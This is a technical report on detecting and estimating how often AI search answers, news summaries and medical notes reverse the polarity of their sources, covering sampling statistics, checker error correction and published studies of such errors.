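The program has to convert verbs about taking a medicine to a single action before it compares polarity. "Stop", "avoid", "skip" and "do not take" all become "take" with the polarity "against", while "continue" and "do not stop" become "take" with the polarity "for". This avoids false alarms when a summary changes "do not take" to "avoid". The program needs a medical dictionary for some verbs, because doctors write "hold the aspirin" to mean that the patient should pause it.

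A change of dose may need its own polarity, because "increase the dose" and "reduce the dose" are opposite instructions even though both tell the patient to take the medicine. The program can handle this by recording "increase the dose" as a separate action.

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system at Amazon Pharmacy. It uses a language model trained on 1,000 examples to extract the core parts of a prescription's directions, such as dose and frequency, then assembles these parts into complete directions. MEDIC is designed to prevent errors in directions, not to compare a summary with its source, but a checker could run the same kind of extraction on both texts and compare the results.

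Jiang and colleagues' CLEAR includes a field for recommendations, such as a follow-up scan in four weeks. It compares recommendations by word overlap or by asking a language model how similar they are, and it has no separate field for their polarity. Adding "no" to a recommendation would barely lower the word-overlap score.

Conditions are harder to compare than polarity because they can overlap. If a leaflet forbids ibuprofen "with kidney disease" and the answer forbids it "with severe kidney disease", both rows are marked "against", but readers may think the answer permits it for patients with mild disease. One solution is to give each group of patients its own row. The row for mild kidney disease would then be "against" in the leaflet and blank or "for" in the answer.

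Implied advice may not produce matching rows. Suppose the hospital writes "Keep the wound dry for two days" and the summary reads "You can have a bath tonight." The program would record one instruction about the wound and another about bathing, then report an omission and an unsupported addition. But a patient who followed the summary would do what the hospital had warned against. A tester can catch some of these cases by giving the unmatched rows from both texts to a person or a language model and asking whether a patient could follow both instructions.

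## How many answers to check, and how to turn flags into a rate

Each check described so far applies to a single answer. To estimate how often a system reverses the polarity of its sources, a tester must also decide which answers to examine and how many.

### What a sample without reversals shows

Suppose a chatbot reverses the polarity of its source in 2% of its answers. A tester who checks 100 randomly chosen answers has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing no reversals. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs to check 149 answers.

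The same calculation gives an upper limit for the rate when a tester finds no reversals. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. If 100 answers contain no reversals, the rate is probably below 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 answers without a reversal.

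The rule assumes that the tester chose the answers at random and would have noticed any reversal. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If labellers catch only 80% of reversals, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75% for 100 answers. The rule also assumes that the answers are independent, and 100 answers from five leaflets provide much less evidence than 100 from separate sources.

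Measuring how often reversals occur requires checking more answers than detecting that they occur. A tester who finds 20 reversals in 1,000 answers can say only that the rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many answers.

### Looking where reversals are likely

Labelling goes further if the tester takes extra answers from sources that contain a prohibition, a contraindication (a reason not to use a treatment) or an exception. The tester then has to weight the results, because the sample no longer resembles the population. If group *g* makes up a share *W* of all answers and has a reversal rate *r* in the sample, then

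rate = Σ *W*g × *r*g.

In this invented example, a chatbot has given 100,000 answers, and people label 400 from each of two groups.

| Source | All answers | Labelled | Reversals found | Answers each label stands for | Estimated reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a prohibition, contraindication or exception | 20,000 | 400 | 32 | 50 | 1,600 |
| Has none | 80,000 | 400 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 800 | 33 | | 1,800 |

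The estimated rate is 1.8%, plus or minus 0.7 percentage points. Without the weights, the estimate would be 33/800, or 4.1%. A simple random sample would need about 1,560 answers to be as precise.

The correction can matter just as much in real data. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents and oversampled those containing scripts, which made up 40% of the sample but 11.5% of the population. Weighting lowered the estimated rate of flaws from 38.7% to 27.3%. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) points out that a pooled rate without weights doesn't estimate any well-defined quantity.

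The tester can't skip the safer group, because one more reversal there would raise the estimate by 0.2 points, four times as much as one more in the risky group. Oversampling also helps less when the risky group is small or the other group has many reversals. If only 10% of the sources had prohibitions, and the reversal rates were 8% for those sources and 1% for the rest, splitting the labels equally between the two groups would be slightly less precise than sampling at random. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) found only modest gains from oversampling groups of student essays, probably because the groups with the most variable errors were small.

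A tester can also give every answer its own chance of selection and weight each selected answer by one divided by that chance. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this with a model's risk scores. For the same number of labels, its samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. But in a simulation, relying too heavily on the scores made the interval 2.9 times wider than a moderate setting did, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

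### Why most flags are false alarms

An automatic checker can read all 100,000 answers, but it can miss reversals and flag other answers by mistake, so the number of flags isn't a reliable count of reversals. Its sensitivity is the share of reversals it flags, and its specificity is the share of other answers it passes. The chance that a flagged answer is a reversal depends on both, and on the base rate, the share of all answers that are reversals.

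With a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, 10,000 answers divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The checker flags 5.85% of the answers, nearly six times the true rate, and only 90 of the 585 flags (15%) are real reversals. Raising the sensitivity to 99% would increase that share to 17%, but raising the specificity to 99% would increase it to 48%. If reversals are rare enough, even a tiny false-alarm rate can make many of the flags wrong. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a base rate of 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other items makes about half the flags false.

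Existing checkers have this problem in a related task. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models on spotting fabricated or incorrect references in scientific papers. The models wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of valid references. If 2% of references were bad, about 16% of the flags from the best independent checker would be right. For the checkers that flagged most freely, under 3% would be right, hardly better than the 2% expected from picking references at random. These figures don't concern reversals, but the same arithmetic applies to a checker for reversals.

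### Correcting the flagged share

If a tester knows the checker's sensitivity and specificity, the true rate follows from the flagged share. Flags come from reversals that the checker catches and from other answers that it wrongly flags, so

flagged share = sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate).

Solving for the rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the authors of *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is:

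rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085 / 0.85, which recovers the 1%. But the result is very sensitive to an error in the specificity.

| Specificity the tester assumes | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| 94% | −0.18% |
| 95% (the true value) | 1.00% |
| 96% | 2.15% |

A rate can't be negative, but an estimate of it can. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, warns that a negative estimate is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to find pairs of similar comments in peer reviews, sets negative estimates to zero. A reader who sees only the zero may think that the checker found no cases of the problem, so it's better to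 report the original value too.

Testers seldom know the specificity to within one percentage point. The peer-review study's classifier got 91 of 94 pairs right, an estimated specificity of 96.8%, but with so few pairs the true value could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. Estimating specificity precisely takes many labelled answers that are not reversals, which is why Pinterest bases the size of its validation samples on them.

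The sensitivity and specificity must also be accurate for the answers being checked. When Kim and colleagues reworded their prompt, the same model's false-alarm rate changed by 10 to 37 points. Sensitivity measured on easy artificial reversals, such as the short pairs in a flip test, may be too high for real ones. If people check only the flagged answers, the tester can't measure sensitivity, because the missed reversals are among the unflagged answers.

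Applying a checker's error rates from one system to another can even reverse a comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. When Fiedler measured a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applied them to both, the corrected estimate put Gemma's accuracy 33 points below Qwen's, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded zero. The judge graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. A tester comparing the reversal rates of two chatbots should therefore measure the checker's errors separately for each.

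### Combining a few human labels with many flags

If people are going to label answers anyway, they could count the reversals directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than a direct count using the same labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough to meet this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. For a reversal rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the condition requires a specificity of about 99.3%.

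Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the flagged share and subtracts the checker's average error on a random sample that people have labelled. Let *F* be the flagged share of all answers, *f* the flagged share of the labelled sample, and *h* the share of the sample that people call reversals. The estimate is

rate = *F* − (*f* − *h*).

Suppose the checker flags 5.85% of 100,000 answers. People label 1,000 of them and find 11 reversals, while the checker flags 65 of the same 1,000. The estimated reversal rate is 5.85% − (6.5% − 1.1%), or 0.45%. This is less than half the 1.1% that people found, only because the sample contained a slightly higher share of flags than the full set. Most flags are false alarms, so a few extra flags shouldn't change the estimate this much.

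A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ for the checker:

rate = *h* + λ(*F* − *f*).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it is the human count. The tester chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. Here that is about 0.15, so the estimate is 1.1% + 0.15 × (5.85% − 6.5%), or 1.0%.

The next table compares the methods for this example, which has a true rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Each method uses 1,000 human labels, and the margins are for an approximate 95% interval.

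| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.62 |
| PPI++ | ±0.58 |
| Human labels on 500 flagged and 500 unflagged answers, weighted | ±0.33 |

The first two methods are worse than ignoring the checker, and PPI++ is only slightly better. If the checker's specificity were 99.5%, PPI++ would make the 1,000 labels as informative as about 2,400 labels without the checker, so improving the checker may save more work than choosing a better formula.

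Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same ranking of the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for the original method and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The true preference rates were all near 50%, so the widths themselves don't apply to rare reversals.

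The last method in the table also oversamples, using the flags to define the groups. The tester multiplies the share of flagged answers by the reversal rate that people find among them, does the same for the unflagged answers, and adds the results. This method does best here because people see far more reversals. It is weakest in the unflagged group, where 500 answers contain only half a reversal on average. If people find none, the usual formula gives that group zero uncertainty, although by the rule of three its rate could be as high as 0.6%. A similar method in *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) produced intervals that missed the true value far too often when the event was rare and labels were few.

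Rogan–Gladen still has one advantage. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when reversals are more common in the labelled set than in the population, provided the checker's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference is biased in this case unless the tester weights the labels. Rogan–Gladen therefore suits a tester who has a ready-made set of labelled reversals and no budget for a new random sample.

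The labels used to correct a checker should be separate from those that trained it or set its threshold, or the interval will be too narrow. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations that used the same labels to fit the predictor and to make the correction. With a tenth of the data labeled, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time.

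### What to report

A reversal rate is hard to interpret or compare with others unless the report states six things.

- *Unit.* The rate may be per answer, per claim or per view. Pinterest counts views, so an item that a million people saw counts a million times. A reversed answer to a popular question would raise a rate per view much more than a rate per answer.
- *Source sample.* Readers need to know which system gave the answers, when, and to what questions. They also need to know how the tester chose the answers and weighted them.
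- *Labels.* This covers the definition of a reversal, the treatment of partial reversals, who did the labelling, and how well the labellers agreed before any discussion. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen formula can also correct for labellers' mistakes. If labellers catch 90% of reversals but mislabel one sound answer in 200, they will report 1.4% when the true rate is 1%.
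- *Checker errors.* The report should name the model, prompt and threshold, and give the sensitivity and specificity with the number of labelled answers behind each. It should also show the flagged share before and after correction.
- *Interval.* Fiedler recommends stating which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. One that ignores the uncertainty in the specificity can be far too narrow.
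- *Severity.* Serious reversals need their own rate, with the same weights. If six of the 33 reversals in the oversampling example could cause serious harm, and all six came from sources with a prohibition, contraindication or exception, they stand for 300 of the 100,000 answers, or 0.3%.

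## How often search answers and news summaries contradict their sources

The main studies of search answers and news summaries don't count reversals of polarity separately. The closest measure is the share of claims that a cited page contradicts, which Xu and colleagues put at 2.7% for Google's AI Overviews. That figure also includes wrong dates, wrong names and pages that changed after Google wrote the answer, and it misses some kinds of reversal because of the study's design.

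### Contradicted claims in AI Overviews

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches on Google and got 7,583 AI Overviews. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each Overview into claims and compared every claim with the text of all the pages the Overview cited. This gave 98,020 verdicts from 7,491 Overviews. The other 92 contained no claims or cited only social media pages, which the researchers didn't collect.

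| Label | Claims | Share | Could it include reversals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 82,933 | 84.6% | Only if the model missed them |
| Vague | 4,271 | 4.4% | Only if the model missed them |
| Ambiguous (cited pages conflict) | 1,367 | 1.4% | Yes, of one of the pages |
| Incorrect (a cited page contradicts the claim) | 2,609 | 2.7% | Yes, along with other errors |
| Omitted (no cited page mentions the claim) | 6,840 | 7.0% | Only if the model missed them |

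The prompt for the "incorrect" label includes one example of a real reversal, in which the claim is that Python 4.0 came out in January 2026 and the page says no Python 4.0 is planned. But under the same prompt, the label also covers Overviews that swap two numbers. Sport accounted for half of the searches, and the facts people look up about a match are mostly scores, times and names. Reversals are therefore probably a minority of the 2,609.

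Some of the contradictions arose only after Google wrote the Overview, because the researchers sometimes collected the cited pages hours or days later, when pages about the weather or school closures had already changed. If an Overview correctly said that a school was open and the school district then changed its page to "closed", the claim would appear to say the opposite of its source. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, mainly because of weather searches. Xu and colleagues treat their combined figure for incorrect and omitted claims as an upper limit.

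The true rate of reversals could be higher than this figure, because the model that extracted the claims was instructed to leave out "advice, instructions, recommendations to the reader". An Overview that told people to hold down someone having a seizure would have produced no claim to check. Advice with a named source could still be extracted, since the prompt keeps statements that an organisation recommended or warned about something. Health had the highest share of supported claims of any category, at 94.8%, but that figure comes from only 74 Overviews and excludes their direct advice, where a reversal could do the most harm.

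Reversals may also be among the ambiguous claims. If one cited page calls a food safe and another calls it unsafe, an Overview that picks either answer reverses one of its sources. Some of the incorrect claims might also be ambiguous, because 54.7% of them came from Overviews that cited at least one social media page that the researchers didn't collect. If that page supported the claim and the other page contradicted it, the right label would be "ambiguous" rather than "clear".

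The 2,609 contradicted claims amount to about one for every three Overviews. If they were spread at random, about 30% of Overviews would contain at least one, but errors usually cluster, so the real share is probably lower. If, for illustration, a tenth of these contradictions were reversals, they would make up 0.27% of claims but affect up to 3.5% of Overviews. Someone with the data could estimate the real proportion of reversals to within about five percentage points by labelling a random 300 of the 2,609.

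A later version of the paper keeps all the figures in the table and adds a check on repeated searches. About half of the searches were for queries that trended on more than one day. Counting each distinct query equally lowers the contradicted share only slightly, from 2.66% to 2.63%. When the same search produced an Overview on two different days, the text was identical in 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages was identical in 0.24%. Testers therefore need to save each Overview with the pages it cites, because they are unlikely to get the same answer again.

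### What 20 verdicts per label can show

Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with all 20 of the "incorrect" ones. Probably at least 86% of all the "incorrect" verdicts were therefore right, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. This means that at least about 2,240 of the 2,609 are likely to be real contradictions.

But the check reveals little about contradictions that the model missed. Most of those would be among the 82,933 claims labelled "clear", of which people rechecked only 20. They disagreed with one label, which Xu and colleagues describe as too generous a verdict on a supported claim. The table shows what different rates of missed contradictions among the "clear" claims would mean.

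| Missed contradictions among "clear" claims | Number missed | True share of contradicted claims | Chance that a sample of 20 contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83 | 2.7% | 98% |
| 1% | 829 | 3.5% | 82% |
| 5% | 4,147 | 6.9% | 36% |
| 14% | 11,611 | 14.5% | 5% |

The last row is unlikely for a capable model, but the sample can barely rule it out. The study's overall accuracy of 95.6% doesn't help, because it weights each label by its frequency and so depends mostly on the same 20 "clear" verdicts. To measure missed reversals, a tester would need to recheck several hundred "clear" claims, preferably from pages with a negation or exception near the matching text.

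### When two answers on the same page disagree

Hu and colleagues counted how often Google's AI Overview and featured snippet for the same search were direct opposites, but didn't compare either answer with its source. In April 2025, they ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of them and a featured snippet for 32.5%, and both appeared on 322 results pages. The full answers were direct opposites in 1.8% of these pairs, and the highlighted parts were opposites in 2.6%. For yes/no questions, the full answers were opposites in 11.1% of pairs.

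The overall rate of 1.8% means that about six of the 322 pairs gave opposite answers, and the published percentages for yes/no questions are consistent with four of 36. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4% overall and from about 4% to 25% for yes/no questions. Most disagreements were of other kinds. The answers differed in a number in 18.7% of pairs and in something else, such as a precondition, in 11.8%.

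When the researchers compared types of question, only yes/no questions produced opposite answers. This makes sense because answers to "how long" or "when" usually differ in their numbers. Testers can find more reversals by asking yes/no questions, but they shouldn't apply the resulting rate to searches in general.

Even the opposite answers may be partly explained by a missing condition. In one pair, the Overview called lunch meat generally safe in pregnancy and recommended heating it, while the snippet said that deli meat isn't safe. Both answers could come from advice that allows the meat only if it's heated. If so, the snippet left out the condition, but neither answer fully reversed the advice.

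The comparison can also miss reversals, because two answers that agree with each other may both reverse their sources.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a question changes the answer. They used 118 questions for which Google showed an Overview for all three versions: neutral, positive and negative, such as "Is it safe...?" and "Is it unsafe...?". They found no statistically significant link between the wording and whether the Overview stressed benefits or harms (p = 0.08). This is mildly reassuring, since an Overview that just agreed with the question could give two people opposite advice on the same subject. But the labels recorded what the Overview emphasised, and an Overview can answer yes while spending most of its words on risks.

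The code of the results pages also contained 157 Overviews that Google had generated but not displayed. Of those with a snippet on the same page, 31% were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the displayed ones. Google evidently withholds some of its worst answers, so a test of the language model alone might find more contradictions than searchers see.

### Why other studies report much higher error rates

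Several studies report error rates of 30% or more, but the errors they count are mostly missing support or poor sourcing. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI company, to test Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 factual questions that OpenAI designed to be hard for language models. *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times article, reports that 85% of Overviews were accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. These figures measure whether the answers were true, not whether they were faithful to their sources.

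Oumi also checked the Overviews against the passages they cited (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). In the second round, the passages supported 67% of 4,876 claims from 1,609 Overviews. Only 39% of the Overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi's checker can apply finer labels, such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "lie", but the published results merge them into "supported" and "unsupported". The unsupported 33% therefore includes both claims that the passages contradict and claims that they don't mention.

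About a third of the claims in the correct Overviews lacked support, while about half of the claims in the incorrect ones were supported.

Oumi's 33% is three times the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues found ambiguous, incorrect or omitted. One reason is that Oumi's checker received only the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues' checker received the full text of each page. A fact from elsewhere on the page would count as unsupported in Oumi's study but as clear in the other. Oumi's checker would also miss any reversal that depends on an exception outside those passages.

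The Star also reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. These numbers match a comparison in Webb that covers only 158 questions, but there they are shares of all the Overviews, including the incorrect ones. As shares of the correct Overviews, they would be about 42% and 60%. The increase is large either way, but it seems to be based on far fewer questions than the 4,326 searches in the article.

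Google said the study had "serious holes" and didn't reflect what people search for. In a fuller reply to Ortiz for *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google also objected to using one AI to grade another on a benchmark "known for being full of errors". Wrong answers in the benchmark would affect the 91% but not the 67%, because checking for support doesn't use the benchmark's answers. The objection to an AI judge applies to both figures. Oumi checked its judges by hand, but the example Webb gives of this is a sample of just 25 accurate Overviews. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about unrepresentative questions was "somewhat valid", but that outside evaluations are crucial for avoiding conflicts of interest.

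The newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is also too high if most searches don't produce an Overview. Google handles about five trillion searches a year, and applying a 9% error rate to all of them gives 51 million errors an hour. If Overviews appeared for only 13.7% of searches, as they did for trending searches, the figure would be 7 million. Even the lower figure assumes that everyday questions are as hard as SimpleQA's, and it includes all errors, not just reversals.

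SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, checks whether cited sources support the medical statements in chatbot answers. They found that between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported. Xu and colleagues cite this range as a share of statements, but it is a share of whole responses, and a single unsupported statement makes a response fail. The two measures differ widely in Xu and colleagues' own data, where 11% of claims lacked proper support but 58% of Overviews had at least one such claim. For GPT-4o with web search, SourceCheckup found about 30% of individual statements unsupported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* concludes that a working link doesn't guarantee full support, even when a model retrieves pages before it answers. Wu and colleagues note that sources sometimes contradicted the responses, but their headline rates count contradiction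 and missing support together.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists rate more than 3,000 news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy problems 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, so the overall 45% doesn't reliably show how often an assistant changes the meaning of a story.

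The EBU and BBC report has chapters on accuracy, quotations, sourcing, opinion and fact, editorialising and context, but none on contradiction. The 20% figure combines any reversals with invented details and outdated information. If a law has changed since an article was published, an outdated answer can match the article and still give the opposite of the current rule.

| Study | What it compares | Main error rate | Separates contradiction from missing support? |
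|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claims with cited pages | 2.7% contradicted, 7.0% not found | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | AI Overviews with snippets | 1.8% direct opposites | Doesn't measure support |
| Oumi | Claims with linked passages | 33% unsupported | No |
| SourceCheckup | Medical statements with cited sources | 50–90% of responses not fully supported | No |
| EBU and BBC | News answers with journalists' criteria | 45% with a significant issue | No |

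These rates cannot be compared with one another, or with the 30.3% of extractive news summaries in which Zhang, Wan and Bansal found at least one problem.

### Which well-known errors were reversals?

Individual cases can't give a rate, but they show that few of the errors reported in the news are clearly reversals. The first, second and fourth cases in this table come from The Star, and the third comes from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

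| Question | Source | AI Overview | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the cellist Yo-Yo Ma enter the Classical Music Hall of Fame? | The organisation's website lists him as a member | There is no record of his induction | Reversal |
| When did the wrestler Hulk Hogan die? | A news headline below the Overview mentions his death | There are no credible reports that he is dead | Reversal, if the Overview drew on that article |
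| Which river is west of Goldsboro, North Carolina? | A tourism website has the right answer, the Little River | The Neuse River | Wrong name |
| When did Bob Marley's home become a museum? | Wikipedia gives both 1986 and 1987 | 1987 | Wrong date, from conflicting sources |

In the Yo-Yo Ma case, Google found the right page, but its answer denied what was on it. The model may have received only part of the 165-name list. If a name is missing from an extract, a model can easily answer that it isn't on the page. Testers should therefore compare answers such as "there is no record" or "there is no evidence" with the full source.

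The health cases that The Guardian published in January 2026 are harder to classify, because the experts it consulted compared the advice with medical knowledge rather than the cited pages. In the most serious case, a Google AI Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK warned that patients who followed this advice might not get enough calories to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. The Overview may have reversed its source, or the cited page may have been about preventing disease or about another pancreatic condition, in which case Google applied sound advice to the wrong people.

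The Overview with the liver test ranges partly reversed its source if the cited page gave separate ranges for different groups of patients. If the page gave only one range, the Overview was faithful to an incomplete source.

A third Overview wrongly listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. This claim would be a reversal if a cited page said the test does not check for vaginal cancer, but only unsupported if no cited page mentioned the connection.

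Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the Overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources. It later removed the Overviews for some searches about liver tests. An answer can misrepresent a reputable source, as happened with the hall of fame's website. Classifying the Guardian's cases requires both the full Overview and the pages it cited that day.

The BBC's first study of news assistants, from February 2025, contains a clearer example. Gemini said that the NHS, Britain's health service, advises people not to start vaping and recommends that smokers use other methods to quit. The NHS does advise non-smokers not to start vaping, but it recommends vaping as a way to quit smoking, so the answer reversed its advice to smokers. A checker that looked only for a sentence against vaping could have passed the answer.

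Two serious errors in Apple's iPhone news summaries embarrassed the company, but neither reversed the polarity of its source. In December 2024, the software combined several BBC alerts into a summary with the invented claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Another summary described the darts player Luke Littler as the world champion when he had only reached the final. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

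## How often medical summaries and instructions reverse their sources

Asgari and colleagues labelled negation errors separately in notes that a language model wrote from medical consultations, and found that about one sentence in 230 wrongly denied something. This is the closest thing to a published reversal rate for medical text. A 2026 audit of commercial products also searched for reversed polarity. The main studies of rewritten discharge summaries, translated instructions and research summaries count reversals together with other errors, so their totals give at best an upper limit on the reversal rate.

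### Negation errors in 450 consultation notes

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly of mock consultations between doctors and actors. GPT-4 wrote nearly all the notes, with a different prompt or workflow in each experiment. Doctors checked 12,999 note sentences against the transcripts and 49,590 transcript sentences against the notes. They found a hallucination in 1.47% of the note sentences, and the notes left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences.

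| Type of hallucination | Sentences | Share of all note sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication (information that isn't in the transcript) | 82 | 0.63% |
| Negation (the note denies a relevant fact) | 56 | 0.43% |
| Contextual (the note mixes unrelated topics) | 33 | 0.25% |
| Causality (the note guesses at a cause) | 20 | 0.15% |
| Total | 191 | 1.47% |

There was about one negation error for every eight notes. Asgari and colleagues call negation errors the most concerning type because most of them contradicted the consultation and appeared in the plan, the part of a note that often sets out next steps for colleagues or patients. The paper shows the severity of each type only in a chart. If 44% of negation errors were major, as with hallucinations overall, there would be about 25 major ones, or 0.19% of sentences. The real share could well be higher, given that most negation errors appeared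 in the plan.

The 0.43% only approximates a reversal rate. The definition covers notes that deny a fact, so a note that turned "no fever" into "fever" might count as a fabrication instead. The definition could also include a denial of something nobody mentioned, which would be unsupported but not reversed.

The figure is also an average over methods of very different quality. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments. One of the best workflows produced only three in 25 notes. Splitting a text into facts can lose a "not" or an "unless", but the paper doesn't report how many of the 54 hallucinations were negation errors. The 450 notes also seem to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison.

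Some of the better prompts told GPT-4 to include all important negations, such as "the patient has no fever". This should keep a note from omitting what the doctor ruled out. But the model also writes more negative statements that it could get wrong, so anyone testing such a prompt should count omissions and reversals separately.

All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first two experiments used prompts from its product. They tested only a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the rate may be very different for current models.

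### Commercial AI scribes in 2026

An AI scribe drafts a note from a consultation for the doctor to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations and collected 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular type of error and once for anything else. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each suspected error that seemed important, and a third model settled their disagreements. At least one error survived this review in 177 notes (31.3%).

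One search was for flipped polarity, where the note says the patient denied something they had reported, or the reverse. It produced 167 important candidates, of which 24 survived. If each was in a different note, they would affect 4.2% of the notes.

That count depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. The reviewing models were told to reject a candidate error if they could defend the note or were unsure. Fox and colleagues repeated the review on a fifth of the notes, asking Claude Opus 5 to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. Under this lenient instruction, the model accepted 63% to 94% of candidates, depending on the type of error. At those rates, about 105 to 157 of the 167 polarity candidates would have counted as errors.

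Doctors seem closer to the lenient standard. One upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors, and another, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12 in a different sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. Either the strict count misses many real errors, or doctors tend to agree when shown an alleged mistake.

The polarity search also didn't cover every reversal. The next table gives six of the study's examples and whether each note has the opposite polarity to the consultation.

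| Consultation | Note | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient reports inflamed knees, and the doctor finds swelling and redness | The patient denies both | Yes |
| The doctor suggests a thumb splint, takes it back and chooses a wrist brace | The thumb splint was applied | Yes |
| On the telephone, the doctor would normally examine the patient but can't | A physical examination, with a description of the rash | Yes, about whether an examination took place |
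| The patient still has to arrange a heart tracing (ECG) | The ECG took place that day | Arguably, since "not yet" became "done" |
| Sudden weight gain is a reason to make urgent contact | Sudden weight gain is a reason to book a routine appointment | No, the urgency changed |
| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | The patient is allergic to aspirin | No, the note invents an answer |

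Fox and colleagues put the splint in its own group because the scribe had treated a withdrawn suggestion as the final decision. They put the weight gain under negation, although both versions tell the patient to get in touch. Adding up their groups therefore doesn't give the number of reversals. The 11 splint findings come from one consultation and represent about two distinct errors, because several searches found the same mistake. The 618 findings in the whole study represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

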